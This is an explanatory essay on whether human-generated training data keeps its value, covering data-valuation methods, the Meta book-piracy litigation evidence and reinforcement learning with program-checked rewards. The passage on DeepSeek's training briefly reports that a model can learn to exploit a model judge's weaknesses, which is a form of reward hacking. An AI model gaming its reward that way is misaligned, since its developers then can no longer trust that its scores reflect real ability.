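# Does human-generated data keep its value as AI models learn from model-generated feedback?

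## What is being claimed, and about which human data?

Human data is anything people made or did that developers use to train an AI model. Some of it is existing work that people made for other purposes, such as books, articles, posts, code and images. Some is commissioned work, which companies pay people to produce for training, such as example answers or comparisons between two answers. The rest is user data, the records people leave when they use a product, including their conversations, edits and the suggestions they accepted or rejected.

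Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from existing works and to be useful largely from commissioned work. Developers now also train them on scores that programs and other models produce. Two claims about the value of human data have accompanied this change, and people often conflate them. The first is that any single creator's work adds almost nothing to a leading model. The second is that human data as a whole matters less than it used to.

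The claim that a single creator's data matters little and the claim that human data as a whole matters little can each be true without the other. If no single novel makes a difference to a model, but a model that has seen no novels writes badly, only the first claim is true. If models come to learn nearly everything by practice, except for one skill that only a handful of hired surgeons can teach, only the second is true.

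### The claim about a single creator

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave the best-known version of this claim on 25 September 2024, in an interview with Alex Heath published by The Verge as *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone*. Heath asked whether Meta might ever pay creators directly for what its models learn from them. Zuckerberg replied that "individual creators or publishers tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". He expected Meta to strike some partnerships where content was important. He said that if other creators demanded that Meta leave their work out, it would do so, and the outcome would not change much.

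He reasoned from Meta's disputes with news publishers. When publishers told Meta to pay or take their articles down, he said, Meta was willing to take them down. He said such disputes "have to get tested by people walking", and that people find out where the value was only afterwards. The comparison is looser than he made it sound. By his own account, Meta's users wanted less news in their feeds, but a model may learn a good deal from pages that nobody would want in a feed.

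OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said much the same in January 2024 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a few weeks after The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. "Any one particular training source, it doesn't move the needle for us that much," he said, according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Surprised At NYT Lawsuit*. His claim is only about training. He also said that OpenAI had wanted to pay the newspaper a lot of money for a different use, displaying its articles in ChatGPT.

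Altman complicated the claim in a separate interview that week, published as Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024). He said OpenAI could respect the newspaper's wish to opt out, but could not avoid training on copies of its articles that other people had posted all over the web without attribution. A withdrawn source may therefore look worthless only because copies of most of its content remain. Blocking a newspaper's website removes much less information than deleting everything its reporters found out would.

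Weeks before Davos, in written evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Its reason was that copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. This doesn't contradict Altman's remark at Davos, which was about one source among many rather than about all copyrighted works at once.

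*Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value to AI?* (Vincent, 2024) addresses that gap. Nick Vincent, who studies the bargaining power of people who supply data, proposed an experiment that could refute Zuckerberg's remark. It would train a model without one person's content, then check which questions the model gets wrong and which facts are missing from its answers. He expected almost no difference for most individuals, and he thought creators should face that. He also found that the remark assumes, without saying so, that creators will never act together. If all of them demanded a stop, he wrote, companies would more or less cease producing models.

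### The claim about human data as a whole

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the fullest case that human data is losing importance. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and has since founded a company to pursue the paper's idea. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts, something scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

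Part of their argument is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data sources that could improve a strong model. Existing work also doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. They expected "experience", meaning data that a model generates by acting in an environment and observing the results, to become the main source of improvement and to far exceed human data in quantity.

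Silver and Sutton also argue that an expert's understanding limits what a model can learn when the expert scores its proposals before anyone has tried them. A strategy that is better than the expert realises gets a low score, and training steers the model away from it. Silver and Sutton would rather base scores on consequences, such as exam results for a tutor, heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant, or measured strength for a program that designs materials.

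Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. That thousand-to-one ratio compares only the amounts of data, and doesn't show how well AlphaProof would have done without the human proofs.

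The paper is also less sweeping than its title. One footnote says that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and a person who reports whether a cake tasted good is giving the kind of grounded score that the authors want. They also sketch a system in which users' satisfaction adjusts the model's goals, so that a small amount of human data guides a lot of practice. If they are right, existing works and expert judgements will matter less, while user data becomes central.

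### Where human data enters training

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in stages, and people contribute something different at each.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model is given the beginning of a passage, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this teaches it grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. The human data used in pretraining is mostly existing works. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, reports totals of more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images for training. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by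 OpenAI's own crawler, and non-public archives that some partners let OpenAI access. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists physical texts that the company acquired.

In mid-training, the model continues to predict text, but it trains on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture with a larger share of mathematics, code, textbooks and long documents. Existing works still make up much of this mixture. It often also includes synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote or rewrote, and some commissioned work. Companies differ on where this stage begins and ends, and some count it as the last part of pretraining.

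Supervised fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it to imitate worked examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. Commissioned work becomes the main source of human data at this stage. For example, a lawyer drafts a contract clause for the model to imitate, or a programmer corrects an answer that another model drafted. User data can supply realistic requests. OpenAI writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work, but it does not say which training stage the data was for.

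Reinforcement learning follows, with scores that can come from people, other models or programs. Comparing two answers and picking the better one is the plainest form of commissioned work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the company engages workers through data platforms to select preferred answers and test the model's safety. When a program or a model gives the score, people may still have written the task, the test or the rubric (a list of criteria for grading an answer). Existing works are also reused at this stage, because old competitions supply problems with known answers and public code often comes with its own tests.

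After a model is deployed, the people using it produce user data that can help train its successor. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback or otherwise allow it. OpenAI may also train on data from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, depending on users' settings.

All three kinds of human data go into current frontier models, but how much each contributes is unclear. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The required form covers sources and broad size ranges, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic breaks the total down by source or by stage. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models whose summaries the lab could not find. The lab grades the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at D+ for usefulness.

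### Total value, marginal value, replacement cost and price

Much of the disagreement comes from using "value" for several different quantities. The total value of a set of data is what a developer would lose if all of it vanished at once. The marginal value, or leave-one-out value, of one item is what the developer would lose if only that item vanished. Replacement cost is the least the developer could spend to get the same result without the item. Price is what a buyer pays.

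Economists have long puzzled over why water, which nobody can live without, costs so little while diamonds cost so much. A household with five identical buckets of water a day would put them to the most urgent uses first.

| Bucket | Use | Worth to the household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drinking | $1,000 |
| 2 | Cooking | $100 |
| 3 | Washing | $10 |
| 4 | Laundry | $3 |
| 5 | Watering flowers | $0.50 |

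The five buckets of water are worth $1,113.50 in total. If any one of them spills, the household stops watering the flowers but still has enough to drink. Each bucket therefore has a marginal value of 50 cents, and the five marginal values add up to only $2.50. If the household also owns a single diamond worth $800 to it, the diamond's total and marginal values are both $800. The water is worth more than the diamond in total, but the diamond's marginal value is 1,600 times that of a bucket of water.

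If a tap down the road now sells water at 20 cents a bucket, losing one bucket costs the household only 20 cents, the price of replacing it. Losing all five costs a dollar, provided the tap never runs dry.

Price depends on all of this and on who is selling. If five neighbours own one bucket each and sell separately, none can charge more than 50 cents, or 20 cents once the tap is there. If they sell as a group and there is no tap, they can charge up to $1,113.50. If the law lets the household take the water without asking, the price may be zero, though the water is as useful as before.

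Zuckerberg and Altman were talking about the value of one creator's work, while OpenAI's evidence to the Lords was about the value of all creators' work together. Zuckerberg's test of letting creators withdraw their work measures its marginal value if they leave one at a time, but its combined value if they leave together. Silver and Sutton's claim is partly about whether AI models have another source to learn from. If practice and machine-made scores can replace human data cheaply, then even creators who bargain as one group cannot ask for much. What creators can charge therefore depends on whether both claims are true.

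Unlike buckets of water, works are not interchangeable. The only good account of a rare operation, or one of a few hundred books in a small language, may be valuable on its own, as a diamond is. The value of each work also depends on how much data a model learns from. According to the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024), Altman expected future models to learn more from smaller amounts of better data. If they do, losing any one of the works they learn from would matter more.

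### What would show each claim to be true or false

Testing the claim about single creators requires an ablation, an experiment that trains a model with and without some data and compares the results. The claim holds for a given creator if the two models differ no more than two models trained on identical data from different random starting points. It fails if the model trained without the creator's work is worse at something users care about and the developer cannot cheaply make up the loss. The test has to cover the creator's own subject as well as general ability, since an average over thousands of questions can hide the loss of one specialty. The experimenters also have to specify whether they remove copies of the work and how much material they treat as one unit. Zuckerberg spoke of creators and publishers together, but a national newspaper's archive is far larger than one blogger's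 work.

A large licence payment to a publisher is limited evidence that the publisher's work improves a model, because the payment may be for other things. OpenAI says that its partnerships may include the right to display content or access to private archives, and that it does not pursue them solely to get data that is already public.

The claim about human data as a whole has to be tested separately for each kind of data. It gains support if models trained on synthetic text match models trained on fresh human writing, if model judges can replace human judges without making the result worse, and if RL produces abilities that human text did not already supply. It loses support wherever removing human input makes the model worse and more practice does not close the gap. The fact that developers still use human data is weak evidence either way, because Silver and Sutton never claimed that they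 had stopped. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used all three kinds about seventeen months after their paper.

Spending is also an ambiguous measure of the value of human data. Developers might pay people more each year while relying on them for a shrinking share of each model's improvement, or they might pay very little for something they could not do without, as households do for water. To tell these cases apart, someone has to hold the budget fixed, move part of it from human work to machine-made data or scores, and see whether the model gets better or worse.

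## How much does one creator's work change a model, and how much do many?

How much a creator's work adds to a model depends on what else is in the training data. A cookbook adds a great deal to a model trained on no other recipes, but almost nothing to one trained on a million. Leave-one-out value measures what the work adds to all the other data in the training set. The main alternative, the Shapley value, averages what the work would add across all possible subsets of that other data.

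### Two ways to divide the credit

Let N stand for all n creators, and let v(S) stand for the value of a model trained only on the works of some group S. The value could be money, or it could be a score on a benchmark, which is a standard test for models. The leave-one-out value of creator i is:

v(N) − v(N without i)

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the other measure in 1953, as a way to divide the gains when people cooperate. Imagine that the creators arrive one at a time in a random order, and that the developer trains a new model after each arrival. Each creator gets credit for the improvement that their own arrival brings. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

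φ(i) = the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of group S arrive before i, where |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values can differ greatly. Suppose two reporters independently publish the same facts about an event, and the facts are worth $1 million to the developer. If either reporter withdraws, the other's article still supplies the facts, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero. Each has a Shapley value of $500,000, because each is equally likely to be added first and credited with the full $1 million.

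Now suppose that one teacher wrote a set of exam questions, another wrote the only answer key, and the questions and key are worth $1 million together but nothing separately. Each teacher's leave-one-out value is the full $1 million, so the two values add up to twice what the material is worth. Each teacher's Shapley value is again $500,000. Shapley values always add up to the total, whereas leave-one-out values can add up to less or more.

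Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for all but tiny cases, because even twenty creators can form more than a million groups, and each group needs its own trained model. In *Data Shapley* (2019), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou estimated the values by adding data in random orders and stopping each time once more data barely changed the model's score. This works for small models, but each order still requires many training runs.

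### A million interchangeable creators

Suppose a million creators supply interchangeable work, and a model trained on the work of some share of them is worth $10 billion × (share of creators included)^0.1. The figures are invented, but what matters is that each added creator raises the model's value by less than the one before.

| Creators who leave together | Loss to the developer | Loss per person who leaves |
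|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 (1%) | $10 million | $1,005 |
| 500,000 (50%) | $670 million | $1,339 |
| 900,000 (90%) | $2.06 billion | $2,285 |
| 990,000 (99%) | $3.69 billion | $3,728 |
| 1,000,000 (all) | $10 billion | $10,000 |

If one creator leaves, the developer loses about $1,000, or one ten-millionth of the model's value. Zuckerberg's remark would be fair to every one of these creators. Yet their leave-one-out values add up to only $1 billion, a tenth of what the model is worth. Each creator's Shapley value is $10,000, because when creators are identical it is always the total value divided by the number of creators, whatever the shape of the curve.

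The middle of the table may discourage creators who hope to gain by acting together. If half of them leave at once, the developer loses only 6.7% of the model's value, or $1,339 for each person who leaves. That is about a third more than the developer would lose if one person left alone. The loss per person approaches $10,000 only when almost everyone leaves.

The formula is least believable for very small groups. It implies that a model trained on one person's work would be worth $2.5 billion, but such a model could hardly produce a sentence. On a realistic curve, the model's value would reach zero before every creator had withdrawn, so a strike would not need everyone, though it would still need far more than half.

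Most of this changes if works are not interchangeable. Suppose there are also 100 surgeons who have written the only accounts of a rare operation. Answering questions about it is worth another $50 million to the developer, and this sum shrinks by the same formula as surgeons leave. One surgeon's leave-one-out value is then about $50,000. If all 100 leave, the developer loses $50 million, as much as if about 49,000 of the general creators left.

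We can learn little from a group's size until we know what could replace its work. A hundred people who hold all the writing on a subject can matter more than tens of thousands whose work resembles everyone else's.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

No developer will retrain a frontier model a million times to find each creator's leave-one-out value. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, use the existing model to estimate the effect of removing one item from its training data.

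Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until they roughly minimise its average prediction error, or loss, over n training items. At that point, the changes that would reduce the loss on each item roughly cancel out. If the developer removes item z, the parameters shift a little, and two quantities determine where they go. One is the gradient g(z), the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The parameters drift that way because training no longer includes the loss on z. The other is the Hessian H, a table that describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. The steeper the curve, the less the parameters move in that direction.

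To a first approximation, removing z moves the parameters by (1/n) × H⁻¹ g(z). The loss on a test question q then changes by:

(1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive result means that the model would answer q worse without z. The estimate is large when training on z changes the parameters in much the same way as training on q would, and few other items do. If a hundred websites repeat what a book says, the parameters would be much the same without the book, so its estimated influence is small. This correctly answers the leave-one-out question, which is about removing only that book, but it is also why the method tends to make well-known works look dispensable.

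Adding up these estimates for a large group can give a badly wrong total, because the approximation assumes small changes. In the million-creator example, the estimates for all creators would add up to $1 billion, a tenth of the true loss. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang, Teo and colleagues, 2019) compared such sums with actual retraining on several datasets. The sums ranked groups surprisingly well, but were often far from the true size of the effect.

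Size is a further obstacle, because a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which researchers have to approximate. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated the Hessian for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched a full collection of 160 billion tokens for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). GPT-6 Astra's training text is more than sixty times as large as that collection.

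Chang and colleagues also found that the passages that most influenced an answer often did not state the fact in question. Ordinary text search was better at finding passages that did. A payment scheme based on influence could therefore reward different people than one based on who published the information.

Some tools can search much larger collections because they solve an easier problem. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, takes a model's answer and finds word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without them. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom note that earlier methods' estimates of the effect of removing data from large neural networks' training sets often correlate only weakly with what happens on retraining.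 Their own method predicted this effect much more accurately, but they tested it on models far smaller than frontier ones.

These methods can help a developer find documents that probably shaped an answer, but none of them can estimate one creator's marginal value to a frontier model reliably enough to base a payment on it.

### One book and the 0.06% figure

In 2023 Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for using pirated copies of their books to train its Llama models. Meta's lawyers argued in *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". They concluded that the authors' books had "insignificant and indeterminable economic value as training data", and that no market for licensing them could form.

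One of Meta's expert witnesses testified that a single book in pretraining changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Vincent quoted the testimony in April 2025 from a Vanity Fair article, after the figure had spread on social media. According to Vincent, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer criticised how people were discussing the figure, objecting that it is hard to interpret without knowing the model's size, the length of training, the details of the benchmarks and, above all, how much results vary between experiments.

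Even models trained on identical data score a little differently. If a benchmark score varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a developer would have to train about 400 models with the book and 400 without it to detect a real effect of 0.06 points by the usual statistical standards.

A result "no different from noise" therefore reflects the precision of the experiment as much as the effect of the book. It sets a rough upper limit on the book's effect on general benchmarks, but an effect of that size could still be worth a lot of money. If 0.06% of performance corresponded to 0.06% of the value of a $10 billion product, it would be worth $6 million. Performance doesn't convert into money that simply, but the test cannot distinguish a book worth millions from one worth nothing.

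It also cannot show how much many books add together. If each of 100,000 books added 0.0001 points to a score, an effect 600 times smaller than the witness's limit, no affordable experiment on one book would detect it. Together, the books would add 10 points if their effects simply summed. They probably would not, given diminishing returns, and the only way to find out is to remove many books at once.

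Meta's lawyers treated "insignificant" and "indeterminable" as if they supported each other, but a quantity that nobody can measure might be large or small. The 0.06% figure partly supports Zuckerberg's remark, because a typical book evidently makes no visible difference to a model's general ability. It doesn't measure how much a book improves a model's answers to questions on the book's own subject.

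### What Meta found when it added many books

Meta also tested groups of books, and documents from the same case made some results public. Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen, a large library of pirated texts, then retrained the model and compared scores. Adding science, technology and fiction books raised the score on a benchmark called BoolQ by 4.5%, while adding fiction alone raised it by 6%. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

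Business Insider treats these gains as percentage points, equating a 5% gain on BoolQ with almost 800 more correct answers out of 15,942. If the gains are relative, they are smaller. A model that scored 70% and improved by 6% of that would gain 4.2 points. The figure of 800 is also too high for a normal test, because the 15,942 questions include those set aside for training. Researchers usually report scores on a validation set of 3,270 questions, where five points is about 160 answers.

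Even the smaller reading is about seventy times the limit that Meta's witness gave for one book. The two results are compatible, just as the table above shows very different effects when one creator leaves and when half of them do. Meta's tests show that books can matter collectively even if no single book does.

The books replaced other data instead of being added to it, which also makes the result more informative. The gain measures how much better the books were than the data they replaced, but not how much Meta would lose if it had no books at all. A model trained without books might do much worse, or web text might make up much of the difference.

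Fiction alone did better on BoolQ than fiction with science and technology books. This could mean that novels are especially useful for this test, but it could equally mean that scores vary by a point or two between runs. The published results do not include the repeated runs needed to tell which explanation is right. Meta also chose which benchmarks to look at, and gains on two of them may not carry over to the rest.

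It is also unclear why the books helped. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each normally supplied with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. One question is whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. Vincent told Business Insider that a model can only really know the answer if J.R.R. Tolkien's books are in its training data, but a model given the passage could find the answer there. The improvement may have come from training on long, coherent prose, which makes a model better at reading the passage, rather than from facts in particular novels. If so, many other sets of novels would have worked equally well, and the improvement did not depend on any one novelist's work.

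The lawsuit gave each side a reason to describe the value of books selectively. Meta wanted each individual book to look worthless but defended copying whole books as necessary. The authors wanted their books to look valuable but replaceable. The Kadrey plaintiffs' *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) points out that Meta had built versions of Llama without LibGen, and argues that the pirated books had only made its models "marginally better relative to some of its competitors". The judge, who ruled for Meta, called books "especially valuable training data" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). An improvement of a few points from a large group of books fits all of these descriptions.

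Companies run many tests like Meta's but seldom publish them. One Meta engineer described running more than 100 ablations while developing Llama 4 and earlier models. Vincent suggested that companies keep the results private because creators could use them to demand payment. Outsiders have good evidence about only a handful of data groups, while developers have much more.

### What a model retains from one book

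A model may learn about a single book even if the book has no detectable effect on its general benchmark scores. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested this by measuring how well models could fill in names missing from passages of particular books. The sample contained 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books compiled for training language models.

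For each book, they drew up to 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hid the name, and asked a model to supply it without naming the book. In one passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is "Grover". The surrounding words rarely reveal the name. People who tried similar passages in earlier research scored zero, so a correct answer suggests that the model remembers the book or something close to it.

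Comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because the books people pirate may also be the ones others discuss online, and a model could learn the names from those discussions. Jia and Nagaraj instead used publication year as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a book is in the dataset but has no other connection with the model's score. Books3 contains an unusually large number of books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, probably because of when the pirate library behind it was most active.

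The method works roughly as follows. Suppose that 60% of sampled books from one year are in Books3, against 20% from another year, and that a model scores one point higher on books from the first year. If Books3 is the only relevant difference between the years, then putting an extra 40% of the books in the dataset raised the average by one point. Inclusion must therefore raise a book's own score by 2.5 points. Jia and Nagaraj did the equivalent with all years at once and obtained these estimates:

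| Model | Average score | Effect of being in Books3 | Effect relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | +1.3 points | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 points | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 point | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | +0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero | – |

In the OpenAI models, having a book in Books3 led to two or three more correct names per hundred. The smaller Llama model showed no effect, perhaps because it has too few parameters to retain such details. The results barely changed when Jia and Nagaraj accounted for each book's ratings and number of reviews.

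They then divided the books by number of reviews on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, and found a larger effect for less popular books. Popular books have summaries, reviews and quotations all over the web, from which a model can learn the same names, while an obscure book may have no substitute. Adding a bestselling author's book to the training data may therefore be worth less to a developer than adding a little-read history of a small town.

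For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj found puzzling. Training on the full text of a famous novel seems unlikely to make a model worse at recalling the characters' names. More likely, publication year is not a valid instrument for these books. Many of the most popular books are classics from outside the years that Books3 favours, and people have quoted them for decades. Publication year would then affect the score through fame as well as through Books3, which would make inclusion look harmful.

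If the instrument fails there, it may be imperfect elsewhere too. The training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo ended in September 2021, so it could not have included later books from any source, and the model's low scores on those books would look like an effect of Books3. Books from the 2010s are also more likely than older ones to exist as e-books, and so to be in other pirate collections. The estimates may therefore reflect the effect of having any digital copy of a book in the training data, rather than the effect of Books3 specifically.

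For Llama, the bias could instead make the measured effect too small. Jia and Nagaraj took the text of every book in their sample, including the comparison group, from LibGen. According to the Kadrey plaintiffs, Llama's training data included LibGen, so many of the comparison books that were assumed to be absent from that data may have been in it.

Jia and Nagaraj wrote that they could refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on performance. They did so only for a narrow kind of performance, by showing that a model trained on a book gets a few more names from that book right. This is useful to know for anyone whose work is the only source on its subject. It doesn't conflict with Meta's evidence, because a model can learn who sat on a branch in one novel without getting better at law, coding or conversation. Names are also among the least valuable things a model could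 learn from most books. The name test can't show whether the same pattern holds for an unusual medical case or a repair procedure, which is a more important question.

### Which group should count?

If one book is worth almost nothing and a large group of books is worth several points, the answer depends largely on which group is measured. Vincent argues that no purely technical method can choose the group. He says the right group for a market or a lawsuit depends on how well data creators can coordinate and bargain. The 0.06% figure matters only if every author acts alone. At the other extreme, if all data creators acted together, they could claim credit for the model's entire performance. Vincent considers both cases unrealistic and would like to see values for economic sectors, companies and interest groups instead.

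He is right that an experiment cannot determine which group to remove. Measuring the effect of all novels together is of little use to a novelist who cannot act with the others. But once someone has named a group, technical facts do much to determine whether its members gain by joining forces. In the million-creator example, even half of all creators gain little by doing so, while 100 surgeons gain a lot. A writers' union would benefit from finding out which case it resembles before making demands.

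Meta's internal planning shows how a buyer chooses the group in practice. According to the Kadrey plaintiffs, the company compared publishers' catalogues with the books it had already collected from Anna's Archive, a larger pirate library, and planned to approach only the publishers "with the largest delta of missing content". An engineer testified that Meta had earlier decided against one source because LibGen already contained 90 percent of it.

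Meta wanted to know how much each publisher's books would add to the data already on Meta's servers. A publisher whose whole catalogue was in a pirate library had nothing to add, however useful its books were. If Meta had been required to delete the pirated copies first, the same calculation would have given a much higher value.

### The cost of writing it all again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel studied 64 language models released from 2016 to 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write each model's training data from scratch. This approach avoids the problem of dividing credit among individual creators. Using wages they considered highly conservative, they put the cost of the data at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model. They therefore argue that paying the people who produced the data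 should be the largest expense in building a language model.

By a rough calculation, paying people to write a large model's training text would cost more than the training run, even at very low wages. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. People writing 1,000 words an hour would need 11 billion hours to produce that much, which is a year's full-time work for more than five million people. The text would cost $11 billion at $1 an hour and $110 billion at $10 an hour. It would cost less than a $100 million training run only if the wage were below one cent an hour, and less than a $1 billion run only if the wage were below about nine cents.

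The conclusion therefore holds at almost any wage. A single wage is still a crude way to value the text, because typing is often a small part of the cost. A 6,000-word scientific paper may report an experiment that took three years, and a short war dispatch may have required a month of travel. An hourly rate for writing greatly undervalues works like these. It also overvalues the billions of posts that people wrote for their own amusement, many of which repeat one another and none of which a developer would pay anyone to write again.

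The assumption that the developer would replace everything is a more serious problem. Reproducing the original collection word for word is almost certainly not the cheapest way to get the same result. The developer could drop duplicates and advertisements, commission a smaller amount of better text, or have models write some of it. In the million-creator example, discarding 90% of the creators reduces the model's value by a fifth, so replacing that 90% would make sense only if it cost less than $2.06 billion. A developer would also build a worse model, or none, rather than spend $110 billion on data for a product worth $10 billion.

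Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is better evidence of how much human effort went into the data than of what its creators could charge. It shows that developers received an enormous amount of work for very little money. A buyer can usually replace an ordinary novel with another one for the price of a second-hand copy. Other works can't be replaced at any wage, such as the letters of people who have died or the measurements of a glacier that has since melted.

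## How does a model learn from feedback that no person gives?

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model can score a model's attempts instead of a person. People have still usually supplied the questions, the answers or the standards, and how much they supply depends on where the score comes from.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both and must be subtracted from each count, which leaves 33 + 20 − 12 = 41.

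The model writes eight answers. It picks each word partly by chance, so the answers differ. Two reach the correct answer, 41, and the other six contain mistakes, such as subtracting the six shared numbers only once and getting 47. A program compares each final number with 41 and gives a 1 for a match and a 0 for anything else.

The eight scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, of 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation:

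Right answers: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73

Wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

For each answer, the training software then works out which small changes to the model's parameters would make that answer more likely. It multiplies those changes by the answer's advantage, averages them over all eight answers, and applies the average to the model. Next time, the model is a little more likely to subtract twelve and a little less likely to subtract six. A person had to ask the question and know that the answer was 41, but didn't write out a solution for the model to copy.

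This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it well known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes training with 16 answers to each question. DeepSeek also limited how far one update could change the model and penalised it for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It gives the same formula for advantages, with 8 to 128 attempts per prompt.

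The size of the push depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean score | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | no update | – |

When all of a model's attempts at a question get the same score, the scores don't show which attempts were better, so K2-Horizon's developers drop the whole group. A question is therefore useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8% of the time, and a group of 128 about 72% of the time. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, even a group of 128 contains a success only about 1% of the time.

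The pretrained model matters a great deal whether a person or a program gives the score, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. The pretraining text makes a decent first attempt possible. Whether RL can then build abilities that the text never contained is a separate dispute. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and says the large amount of mathematics and code among them enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select.

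### A program that checks the answer

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, for example by matching a number against a known answer, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof.

DeepSeek used such rewards to train a model called R1-Zero, starting from the pretrained model and giving it no worked examples. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

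DeepSeek did not use model judges in this training because it had found that a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during a long training run. It also left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

People had written most of what the checking program relied on. DeepSeek used roughly 80,000 reasoning questions, including 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. Its bug-fixing tasks came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and each had tests that the repaired program had to pass.

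Some of the tests came from a model, but these also depended on human work. For several thousand programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then ran solutions that contestants had already submitted, discarded any test that a correct solution failed, and from the rest chose tests that incorrect solutions failed.

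R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build R1, a better product, DeepSeek hired people to rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural conversational style. A model imitated their edits to produce more examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained on a few thousand of these examples before starting RL again.

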